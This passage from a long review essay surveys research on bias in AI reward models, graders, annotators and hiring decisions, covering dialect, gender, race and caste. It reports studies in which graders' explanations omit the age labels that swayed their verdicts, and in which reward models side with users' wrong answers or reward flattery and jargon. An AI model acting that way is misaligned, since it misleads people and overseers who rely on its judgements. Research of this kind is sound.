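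Christian and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates value biases that "cannot be readily overcome via preference modeling". Their results for Llama and Gemma suggest a weaker conclusion. An eighth of the about 850,000 pairs in Unified Feedback, a public dataset, was enough to mitigate the difference between them, and nobody had chosen the pairs for that purpose. The Qwen result better supports their conclusion, although they describe it as exploratory. A closed gap also shows only that two reward models agree, so comparing Llama and Gemma would not reveal a slant that both had from pretraining.

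The experiment shows that the split comes from the pretrained models, but not that it comes from their training text. Llama and Gemma differ in design and training method as well as data, and the cross-tuning experiment with OLMo and T5 had the same problem. To show that dataset bias was the cause, researchers would have to measure how the two companies' training texts treat love and freedom. The reward models that the researchers trained themselves also had only two or three billion weights, and the researchers updated only a small set of added weights, which may have made the inherited values harder to change.

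Scoring "Freedom" above "Love" is also different from rating a person unfairly, but the first could lead to the second. Psychologists have found that recommendation letters describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. A reward model that gives agency words higher scores might therefore favor letters about men, but Christian and colleagues didn't test this.

### From single words to whole answers

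Reward models normally score whole answers. Christian and colleagues point out that earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers, but those answers came from an algorithm that searched for high-scoring text, so they aren't typical.

Mixed results on dialect are a reason for caution. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) applied the one-word method to tokens that appear only in Standard American English or only in other dialects of English, including African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Reward models scored the dialect tokens higher. Elle then gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and in AAVE, each followed by the same correct answer. On average, eight of the ten scored the two versions differently. Rewards were higher after the standard version for algorithm problems, and higher after the AAVE version for logic and planning problems. All the differences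 were small.

The starting model also mattered. In reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, the average difference was 0.41 in favour of standard English when the starting model was the base version of Llama 8B, and 0.19 in favour of AAVE when it was the instruction-trained version. Elle concludes that the preference "is not a fixed artifact of the pre-trained backbone". This doesn't contradict the finding about agency and communion, because one value can persist while another preference changes. But it shows that scores for single words can be a bad guide to scores in context.

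*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a more consistent disadvantage. Reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average on texts in African American Language, a broader name for the same variety, than on texts in mainstream English. They often scored the African American Language versions lower, and they steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the user wrote in African American Language. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could learn to avoid the dialect even if no guideline mentions it.

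### What the preference data add

Reward models also pick up biases from the preference data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) became stronger while the rest stayed about the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, then scored the same pairs.

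Overall, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges 39.4% of the time, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. When commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) acted as graders, they chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

The researchers then examined 2,500 of the training pairs. Where only one answer used list formatting, the original raters had preferred it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a small majority that training can magnify. Under the reward formula, with a β of 10 and answers that differ only in jargon, training on these labels would move a model from choosing jargon half the time to choosing it 85% of the time. The link to the training pairs is weaker for length, flattery and vagueness, because the original raters' preferences on these were similar to those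 of the judges in the test.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases with more preference data. They took answers that raters had rejected, rewrote them to add jargon, vagueness or another of the features, and trained the reward models to score these versions below the preferred answers. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about four points for flattery and five for list formatting. The models had not overrated those two features before, so the training overcorrected.

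Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, make it possible to compare the effect of the base model with that of later training. They asked reward models to choose between answers after a user had suggested a wrong one, using only questions that the model got right without the suggestion. The table gives the results for four of the five models they tested:

| Developer of the reward model | Built on | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
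|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 23.7% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% |

Among Skywork's models of the same size, changing the base from Llama to Qwen made a difference of 7.1 points. Keeping Llama and changing the developer made a difference of 27.5 points. This bias seems to depend more on how the developer trained the reward model than on its base model, though the comparison covers only four models, each tested on a slightly different set of questions.

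Older reward models tend to favour long answers, and developers have curated their data to prevent this. Fein and colleagues also found that several newer models penalise length so heavily that they sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

Some of these biases are easy to remove. The researchers calculated the direction p in which a model's internal activity differs between long and short answers, and subtracted the part of the activity h that lies along it:

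h_new = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the length bias, and the same method reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell by less than one percentage point. The method didn't work for the bias towards siding with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones.

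### When a guideline distorts the labels

A grader that applies a safety rule can learn to recognise what compliance usually looks like. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave eleven models two copies of a harmful answer, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. Most of the models favoured the copy with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies and safe answers often appear together in training data. The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared answers from two different models, where adding apologies changed a model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. All eleven graders are now old models.

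Guidelines may also make models reluctant to say that a text takes a side. In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) used GPT-3.5 to label posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese platform Weibo as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. It labelled most of them neutral, while the researchers and subject experts judged most to be pro-Russian. The researchers also compared the guardrails of four open models by counting how often each refused to complete stereotypes about social groups. Llama 2 refused most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. When the four models then labelled the Weibo posts, they ranked in the same order for how often they chose neutral.

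Rogers and Zhang take this as evidence that stronger bias mitigation makes labels more neutral. The evidence is weak, because two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24. The differences in labelling were also small. If guardrails were the main cause of the neutral labels, Falcon should have stood out, since it often completed the stereotypes, but it also called most posts neutral.

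The prompt may explain some of the drift. It defined a neutral post as one that gives factual updates without assigning blame. One post that the experts counted as pro-Russian reported that Hungary had refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. A reader who knows how such stories circulate on Weibo may see propaganda in it, but a model that follows the definition literally would label it neutral. The experts also worked by correcting GPT-3.5's labels, so their judgements weren't independent of it. A better test would compare versions of one model with and without the guardrails.

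If the effect is real, a guideline meant to keep a model neutral about governments could also stop it from detecting that a text is biased, and an analyst who relied on its labels would underestimate the amount of propaganda.

### Can a rubric keep the writer out of the grade?

A rubric lists the criteria for each mark, so it is a surface guideline for an evaluative judgement. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested a rubric that included an instruction not to penalise grammar, style, informal language or non-standard English. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each with grammar errors, in slang, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked every version out of ten.

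Marks for mathematics and programming hardly changed, but every kind of rewriting lowered the essay marks:

| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama | Marks lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Slang | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

This supports the hypothesis that guidelines fail most where a judgement has no answer key. However, Jadhav and colleagues never ran the test without the instructions, so the penalty might have been much larger without them. Rewriting an argument in slang can also make it less precise, and the researchers set the reference marks themselves. They suggest that the models learned from their training text to link informal writing with poor quality, but they didn't test this.

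*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports a related pattern in tests of GPT-4o on a public collection of more than 25,000 real student essays. When the model did guess whether a writer was a native speaker, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring error for non-native writers was larger when it had identified them correctly. The writers' background may have influenced the scores, but the essays that are easiest to identify as non-native probably also contain the most unusual English, which could affect the scores directly.

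A rubric can exclude a feature only if the model can separate it from the others. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, tested this on 25 base models, using 75 essays from an English test in Taiwan. On the longer tasks, the models' internal activity showed distinct directions for criteria such as grammar and vocabulary. The researchers then gave the model an essay whose grammar they had deliberately worsened. Pushing the model's activity along the grammar direction changed the score, but pushing it along the vocabulary direction changed the score almost as much. The matching direction had an advantage of only about 2% of the effect, so the criteria did not work as separate controls. Human markers have a similar problem, the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks for others. Post-trained models might keep the criteria apart better, but Huang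 and colleagues tested only base models, the largest with about 10 billion weights.

Other experiments keep the text the same and change only what the grader is told about its author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to a person from China. Newer models show a much smaller average effect. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon four texts to mark out of ten, under filenames such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Chen". Each model marked every combination of text and filename 152 times. Claude and Gemini scored the texts about 0.05 points lower on average under "Chen" than under "Sergey", and GPT showed no detectable difference.

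The differences on individual texts were larger than these averages, so an audit that reported only the averages would find almost no bias. Gemini marked an extract from a book 0.35 points lower under "Chen" than under "Sergey", but marked an economics exam answer 0.24 points higher. Claude's differences ranged from −0.28 to +0.22. Popov tested only four texts, so he can't say what makes the effect change direction. He also gave the models no rubric, so it is unclear whether one would have made the marks more consistent.

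A grader's explanation may not reveal whether a label affected its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that labels giving an author's age systematically changed the verdicts of six models, while gender labels made almost no difference. On the more open-ended of two datasets, none of the models mentioned age in its explanations. Two models often mentioned ethnicity labels but showed no consistent preference for any ethnicity.

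The printed mark can also hide a difference in how a model rates two papers. Suppose the model gives one paper a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. With greedy decoding it prints 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an audit of nine models reviewing machine-learning papers, in which biases that looked weak in the printed ratings reappeared in these averages. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts. The difference does not harm an author if only the printed mark is used and it stays the same, but it could matter when an editor ranks papers by the averages or when a paper is close to the boundary between two marks.

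More detailed criteria may not solve the problem. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), short keyword prompts generally worked better than long guidelines when models had to score several qualities at once. The paper recommends having people mark a small set of essays, measuring how far the model's scores are from theirs, and correcting for the difference. This can fix a grader that is too strict with everyone, but adding the same number of marks to every essay doesn't change the gap between native and non-native writers. Closing that gap would require human-marked essays from both groups and a way to tell which group each new writer belongs to.

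## Why can a model pass a bias test and still judge by stereotype?

Developers often check a language model for prejudice by asking it about social groups directly. In one widely used test, the model reads about two people, for example a Black and a White person who are both unemployed, and has to say which of them didn't work hard enough to keep their job. The text gives no clue, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. GPT-4 answered 98% of these questions correctly, according to Bai and colleagues. But when they asked it to match a White and a Black candidate to the jobs of executive and secretary, it tended to suggest the White candidate for executive.

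The first test measures explicit bias, and the second measures something closer to implicit bias. The gap between a model's results on the two is the main evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis, that guidelines work only when a prompt resembles a test for prejudice. Many models show a gap, but its size depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and some of the best-known figures have other explanations.

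### A test for people, adapted to models

Psychologists developed indirect tests because people who say they believe in equality don't always act that way. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, "flower" shares a key with "pleasant", and in another it shares a key with "unpleasant". Someone who is faster in the first round associates flowers more strongly with pleasant things than with unpleasant ones. To test for prejudice, researchers use social groups instead of flowers.

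Apsel and Jones (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that psychologists disagree about what the test measures. The traditional view is that it reveals attitudes people can't or won't report. A newer view is that it reflects which ideas often occur together in a person's surroundings, whatever that person believes. Pretraining teaches a language model this kind of pattern. If the newer view is right, a model should show the same associations as people, and those associations needn't reflect an opinion about anyone.

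Bai and colleagues replaced reaction times with a written list. Their prompt gives the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about home and work, and asks it to write one of the names after each word. The score is

bias = N(Julia, home) / N(Julia) + N(Ben, work) / N(Ben) − 1

where N(Julia) is the number of words the model gave to Julia and N(Julia, home) is how many of those were about home. A score of 0 means no pattern, 1 means the model followed the stereotype on every word, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time. In one run with "girl", "boy" and 14 school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" five of the seven humanities and "boy" five of the seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it gave all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", for a score of 1.

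The researchers tested 21 stereotypes on eight models, all now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They found bias on 19 of the 21, though for sexual orientation it favoured gay people. Overall, the average score was 0.42 standard deviations above zero, a moderate effect. The t statistic they report is 76, which is so large because they used 33,600 prompts.

In a second test, the models made decisions. For example, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The effect was about half as large, at 0.22 standard deviations. If each decision is counted as stereotyped or not, the models followed the stereotype about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. In the version published in *PNAS*, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form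 biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also report that the models refused 20% of the decision tests and none of the word tests.

### Newer models on the word test

Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on models from 2024 and 2025, using 15 of the stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They compared ordinary answers with answers the models gave after writing out their reasoning.

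| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all of them still showed clear bias. Reasoning removed about 70% of it in the GPT and Claude families and made no significant difference in the other two. The Claude result is more convincing than the GPT result because it comes from one model with reasoning switched on and off, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models.

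Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning disrupts all learned associations by using words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning didn't significantly change those associations in any of the models. They suggest that reasoning brings in values that post-training emphasised, which cover race and gender but not the word "cause". If so, whether a model applies a guideline depends on its settings as well as on the prompt. Developers increasingly switch reasoning on by default, so a bias score from a model without it may not reflect the product people use. Apsel and Jones didn't measure decisions, so the lower scores could also mean only that the models recognised a well-known bias test.

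The gap also appears for groups that the original test left out. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports no bias when researchers asked models openly about transgender people. But in the word test, the models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender" in every language tested.

### Verdicts on people who speak a dialect

A prompt can also signal a group without naming it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models only a sample of someone's writing. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities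 of different adjectives as the next word. They also tried unmatched tweets by different people and got similar results overall.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the three oldest models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Among human attitudes, these associations most closely resemble white Americans' prejudices in the 1930s. The same three words were among the five that participants in a 1933 study most often chose to describe African Americans. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans by name, the top adjectives were all positive.

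The dialect also affected decisions. The models linked its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial for an unspecified crime, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant's statement was in AAVE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with AAVE and 22.8% with standard English.

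These figures show that dialect alone shifted the odds. Hofmann and colleagues ran further tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors couldn't adequately explain the result. But the figures don't predict what a chatbot would say if asked to try a case. The statement was the only evidence, so a fair judge would have acquitted everyone in the first trial. The researchers also read the verdict from the probabilities of two words, which left the models no opportunity to refuse.

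Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, to see what the later training had changed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, it did not change significantly, moving from −1.15 to −1.03. The gap between open statements and hidden stereotypes therefore widened because the open statements improved. The two models may differ in other ways too, but the pattern follows from the reward formula if nothing in the preference data rewards treating African American English and Standard American English equally. Hofmann and colleagues note that common preference datasets contain no such examples.

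The dialect gap persists in much newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 35 short texts written in both varieties. The models answered yes or no to questions about each text or its writer. The table shows how much more or less often they said yes to the AAVE version.

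| Question | Average difference (percentage points) | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The largest figure, for "professional", is the hardest to interpret because the word describes a social convention, and the ratings could reflect how employers tend to see the dialect. Törnberg objects that AAVE has its own grammatical rules and that nothing about the language justifies the penalty. The answers about hiring and intelligence are clearer evidence of bias because they concern the person.

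Two design choices may have enlarged the gaps. Törnberg mostly ran the models at a temperature of zero, which can make a model with a slight preference for one answer give that answer every time. The texts were also written for the experiment, with features of the dialect added systematically. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of such features produces stronger stereotypes, so ordinary writing might have a smaller effect.

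Making the dialect more conspicuous doesn't necessarily reduce bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of paired tweets on a scale, seeing either one tweet at a time or both versions together. The bias was stronger when they saw both, even though the difference in dialect is then hard to miss and might be expected to trigger a guideline.

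### What happens as alignment training proceeds

Comparing finished products can't isolate the effect of alignment, the post-training that brings a model into line with its developer's values. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small base models themselves, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, using direct preference optimisation on a public dataset meant to make answers harmless. They measured explicit and implicit bias every 100 training steps. Explicit bias fell, almost disappearing in the 3B model, while implicit bias stayed within the same range throughout.

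This is good evidence that one common kind of training can change a model's open statements without changing its associations. It doesn't show that the associations are hard to change through training, because the researchers didn't use any data aimed at changing them.

The two scores also have different neutral points. In the explicit test, the model rates its agreement with a stereotyped statement, and an unbiased model should score 0. In the implicit test, it fills the two blanks in a sentence such as "___ relates to good as ___ relates to bad" with names from a list of ten, five from each group. The answer counts as stereotyped if both names fit the stereotype. A model choosing two names at random would give a stereotyped answer 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9), and one that always chose a name from each group, in random order, would do so 50% of the time.

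Zhao and colleagues don't give this baseline, but it changes what some of their results mean. They also tested six larger finished models, whose implicit bias scores for race were between 27% and 46%, which is weak evidence of racial bias at best. For gender and occupation, the scores ran from 73% to 100%, well above either baseline. Explicit bias on that subject wasn't always low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 55% of the stereotyped statements, perhaps because many of them matched real employment figures.

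Alignment may not be the only reason for low explicit scores. Among the base models that Zhao and colleagues tested, explicit bias fell as size increased, reaching 3% in Llama 3.1 405B. The aligned version of that model averaged 21% across the six stereotypes. The comparison is uncertain because a base model may score low simply by failing to answer the question properly, but the result doesn't fit the simple explanation that pretraining creates explicit bias and alignment hides it.

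### When "black" means a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment could increase implicit bias, and they examined the model's internals to find out why. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. In explicit prompts, the model rated its agreement with statements linking "black" to negative traits, guilt or weapons. In implicit prompts, it had to match "black" and "white" with two words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", using each colour once. An unbiased model would match "black" with the negative word half the time.

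Alignment cut explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's implicit bias was only 38.5%. When they told it to treat the words purely as colours, its implicit bias was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction. The aligned model therefore seemed to treat "black" and "white" as colours unless something made clear that they meant people.

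Sun and colleagues tested this reading on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the model's internal activity for "black" and "white" from the word task into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They scored the result as

race blindness = ΔP(colour) − ΔP(race)

where each ΔP is the average change in the probability of that answer after the copying. A positive score means that the activity represents colour more than race. The finished model scored 0.188 for "black" and "white" in the word task and 0.189 when the prompt said they were colours. With names it scored −0.345, so it could still represent race when the context was clear. The base model scored −0.022 in the word task, which means it kept both meanings about equally available.

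The researchers propose that the model's safeguards respond to the idea of race, so they stay inactive when the model doesn't represent it. They then tried restoring the idea in two ways:

- They replaced the activity for "black" and "white" with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white". This reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%, and it worked best in the early layers.
- They fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which the two words referred to race. This reduced implicit bias to 42.4%. Training only the early layers worked as well, and training only the late layers reduced it to 58.7%.

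The early-layer training also reduced explicit bias, from 61.1% in the finished 8B model to 11.5%. The 8B model had started with far more explicit bias than the 70B version. Training all the layers lowered it to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a proper answer to 16.8% of prompts, compared with 3.7% after early-layer training.

The copying experiment supports the explanation more clearly than the fine-tuning experiment does. The fine-tuning examples clarified the meaning of two words, but many of the answers also described discrimination against Black people, which could have reduced the bias by itself. Neither experiment directly showed a safeguard switching on, so that part of the explanation remains a hypothesis.

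The rise to 91.4% may also be less troubling than it looks, because the model may be taking "black" as a colour. Pairing it with "revolver" or "tragic" could then reflect phrases about black metal and dark moods rather than a view about Black people. Sun and colleagues still count these pairings as bias because a reader could reasonably take them as racial. That standard is sensible for published text, but it makes the figure a poor measure of how the model would judge a person. The same ambiguity affects GPT-4's perfect score on pleasant and unpleasant words. Bai and colleagues found less bias with African names than with the word "black".

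The result with names is more relevant to judgements of people, and at 38.5% it leans against the stereotype. According to the weak form, the guidelines should not affect an indirect word task like this one, but a name was enough to trigger them.

### Seven models on seven tasks

The earlier caste example, in which a model refuses to choose a temple leader, comes from an April 2026 audit by Kumar and colleagues. They all work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products and so benefits if buyers think models need more checking. The audit is still useful because it tests how models treat the same groups across seven tasks, from open choices to filling in blanks. Kumar and colleagues write in their summary that models "counter stereotypes on explicit probes but reproduce them on implicit ones", but the audit's tables only partly support this.

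The main measure is the share of prompts, excluding refusals, in which the model chose the stereotype. The table below gives the averages for the two explicit tasks and the four implicit tasks, followed by the results for one task of each kind. In the explicit decision task, the model chooses between two people for a position or a privilege. In the implicit role task, it writes profiles of two people and gives each a job.

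| Model | Explicit average | Implicit average | Decision task | Role task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

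In four of the seven models, the explicit average is higher than the implicit one, the opposite of the pattern described in the summary. Kumar and colleagues highlight a gap of 0.43 between two tasks in GPT-5.4-mini as their sharpest example, but the model scored higher on the explicit decision task than on sentence completion, which they class as implicit.

When the models answered a decision prompt, they almost always chose the stereotype. A refusal can therefore hide a preference by keeping the model's choice out of the results. It is unclear how much refusals hide here. GPT-5.4-mini answered 1,227 of the 2,478 decision prompts, so it made a stereotyped choice on about half of them. GPT-OSS-120B's score rests on only 136 answers. Refusals don't explain most of the missing answers, since the two versions of Grok answered about 15% of the decision prompts and refused less than 6% of prompts.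 The researchers checked 50 decision answers by hand and found no scoring errors, but that doesn't show how the models would have answered the other prompts.

Some of the implicit tasks test whether a model knows a stereotype but can't show whether it applies it. In the role task, the model has to assign roles "based on common societal perceptions", which is a request for the stereotype. In the fill-in-the-blank task, it has to choose the group that best fits a description such as "pure and sacred". A model that knows about caste will answer "Brahmin", as would a sociologist who opposes the caste system. All seven models scored about 0.99 on that task.

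The models refused 8.7% of the fill-in-the-blank prompts about caste when the description was insulting, but 1.0% when it was flattering. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. The guidelines seem to make the models refuse insults more often than praise, although reserving praise for one group can be just as unfair.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that models do worse on biases with fewer published tests, and suggest that developers neglect biases that nobody measures. Caste scored 0.73 with one test, while race scored 0.61 with seven. But gender scored 0.65 with eight, the same as bias about rich and poor countries, which had one.

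### Does an association change a decision?

A model could link a group with a trait and never use that link when judging a person. It may even need the link, because a model that has never connected "Chamar" with "polluted" can't recognise the pairing as an insult. Bai and colleagues accept this point and don't recommend removing every implicit association. They propose using the word test as an early warning and following it up with tests of decisions.

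Their evidence that the two are connected comes from GPT-4, where each increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If the chance of such a decision was 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1. But the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt to pair the results, so GPT-4 had already written its word list when it made the decision. Some of the link may come from a tendency to stay consistent with that list. The connection also looks weaker across models, because larger models had higher scores on the word test but not on the decision test.

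Törnberg's results show that models can associate a group with worse traits and still favour it in decisions. In a second experiment, only the first name in the text changed. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with distinctively Black names as less self-disciplined than people with White names, by an average of 6 percentage points. Eighteen also rated them as more aggressive, though by only 1.2 points, and the difference was statistically significant in just one model. Yet all 19 models rated them as more hireable, by 3.1 points. For Arab names, the advantage in hireability was 7.6 points.

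Törnberg suggests that developers corrected hiring decisions based on names because auditors test those most often, but did not correct the traits associated with the names. The experiment included no base models, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, post-training changed the judgement but not the association, which is nearly the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. In the dialect experiment, by contrast, ratings were lower for both traits and hireability. Whether an association affects a decision may therefore depend on the cue, since developers know to look for names.

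A small lean can become a clear preference when a model has to give one person the better option and another the worse one. Bai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, and whether that person should have a certain task or role. For favourable assignments, it said yes 97% of the time for people from marginalised groups and 93% for others. For unfavourable ones the figures were 85% and 59%, so a difference remained. When it considered female students one at a time, it approved of science for 91% and humanities for 100%, a much smaller gap than when it had to divide the subjects between a girl and a boy. An employer who scores each application separately may therefore see less bias than forced-choice tests suggest, which is one reason to look at experiments with whole CVs.

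## What happens when a model told to be fair rates job applicants?

Hiring is the most direct test of a written guideline on a judgement with real consequences, because an employer can put a fairness rule in the prompt, such as telling the model to ignore race and gender, and then ask for a decision on a CV. These instructions removed nearly all the measured bias in simple tests but often failed in more realistic ones. In most chat models, the remaining bias favoured women and Black applicants, the opposite of what would be expected from old stereotypes in the training text.

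### One CV, two names

Researchers test language models for hiring bias by giving them matched CVs that differ only in the name and sometimes the pronouns. The method comes from labour economics. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, as Gao and colleagues recount.

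Only the pairs with two different answers affect the result. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant gets a callback, c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant does, and N is the total number of pairs, then

gap = (b − c) / N

Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs of applicants through GPT-3.5-turbo. Only the White-named applicant got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names, but its answer changed with the name in 3,643 pairs (15%), and in about 1,460 of those the White-named applicant got the callback. The average gap can therefore be much smaller than the share of applicants whose result depends on their name.

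A gap in scores also doesn't show whether the model raised one applicant's score or lowered the other's. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an experiment with a control, the same CV with no name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score when the CV had either a man's or a woman's name. One Claude model gave a well-qualified applicant a higher score with either. Comparing two named CVs wouldn't reveal an effect that applies to both.

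### Short instructions to Claude 2

An early test made written guidelines look very effective. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) examined Claude 2, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 scenarios, each calling for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to offer a job, approve a loan or grant a visa. "Yes" always favoured the person. They filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, making 9,450 prompts. A second version used names to signal race and gender instead of stating them.

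They measured discrimination in log-odds:

score = log-odds of "yes" for the group − log-odds of "yes" for a 60-year-old white man

A score of 0 means equal treatment. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

Without a fairness instruction, Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and it was less favourable to people over 60. The racial effect was smaller when the prompt gave only a name instead of stating the person's race. Rewriting the scenarios in other styles changed the size of the effects but not their direction.

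The researchers then added instructions to the prompts. In one of the most effective, they told Claude 2 that discrimination was illegal. In another, they asked it to decide as if the protected characteristics had been removed from the profile. With these instructions, the average score was about 0.15, enough to move a 50% chance to about 54%. The new decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the instructions reduced bias without making the model give everyone the same answer.

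This result counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, since a few sentences of instruction changed how the model rated people. They also reduced its bias against older people, a bias that matches a familiar stereotype. But the conditions favoured the guideline. Each scenario was about a paragraph long, many stated the person's race and gender outright, and the instruction came just before the decision.

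### Adding the details of a real vacancy

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like one from a real employer. They had four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3) decide whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They added names and pronouns to 111 real CVs to signal that the applicant was a Black or White man or woman.

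They tested four anti-bias instructions and averaged the results:

- a reminder that discrimination by race, gender or pregnancy is illegal;
- a longer warning from Tamkin and colleagues, which also rules out favouring historically disadvantaged groups;
- a request to check the assessment for hidden assumptions;
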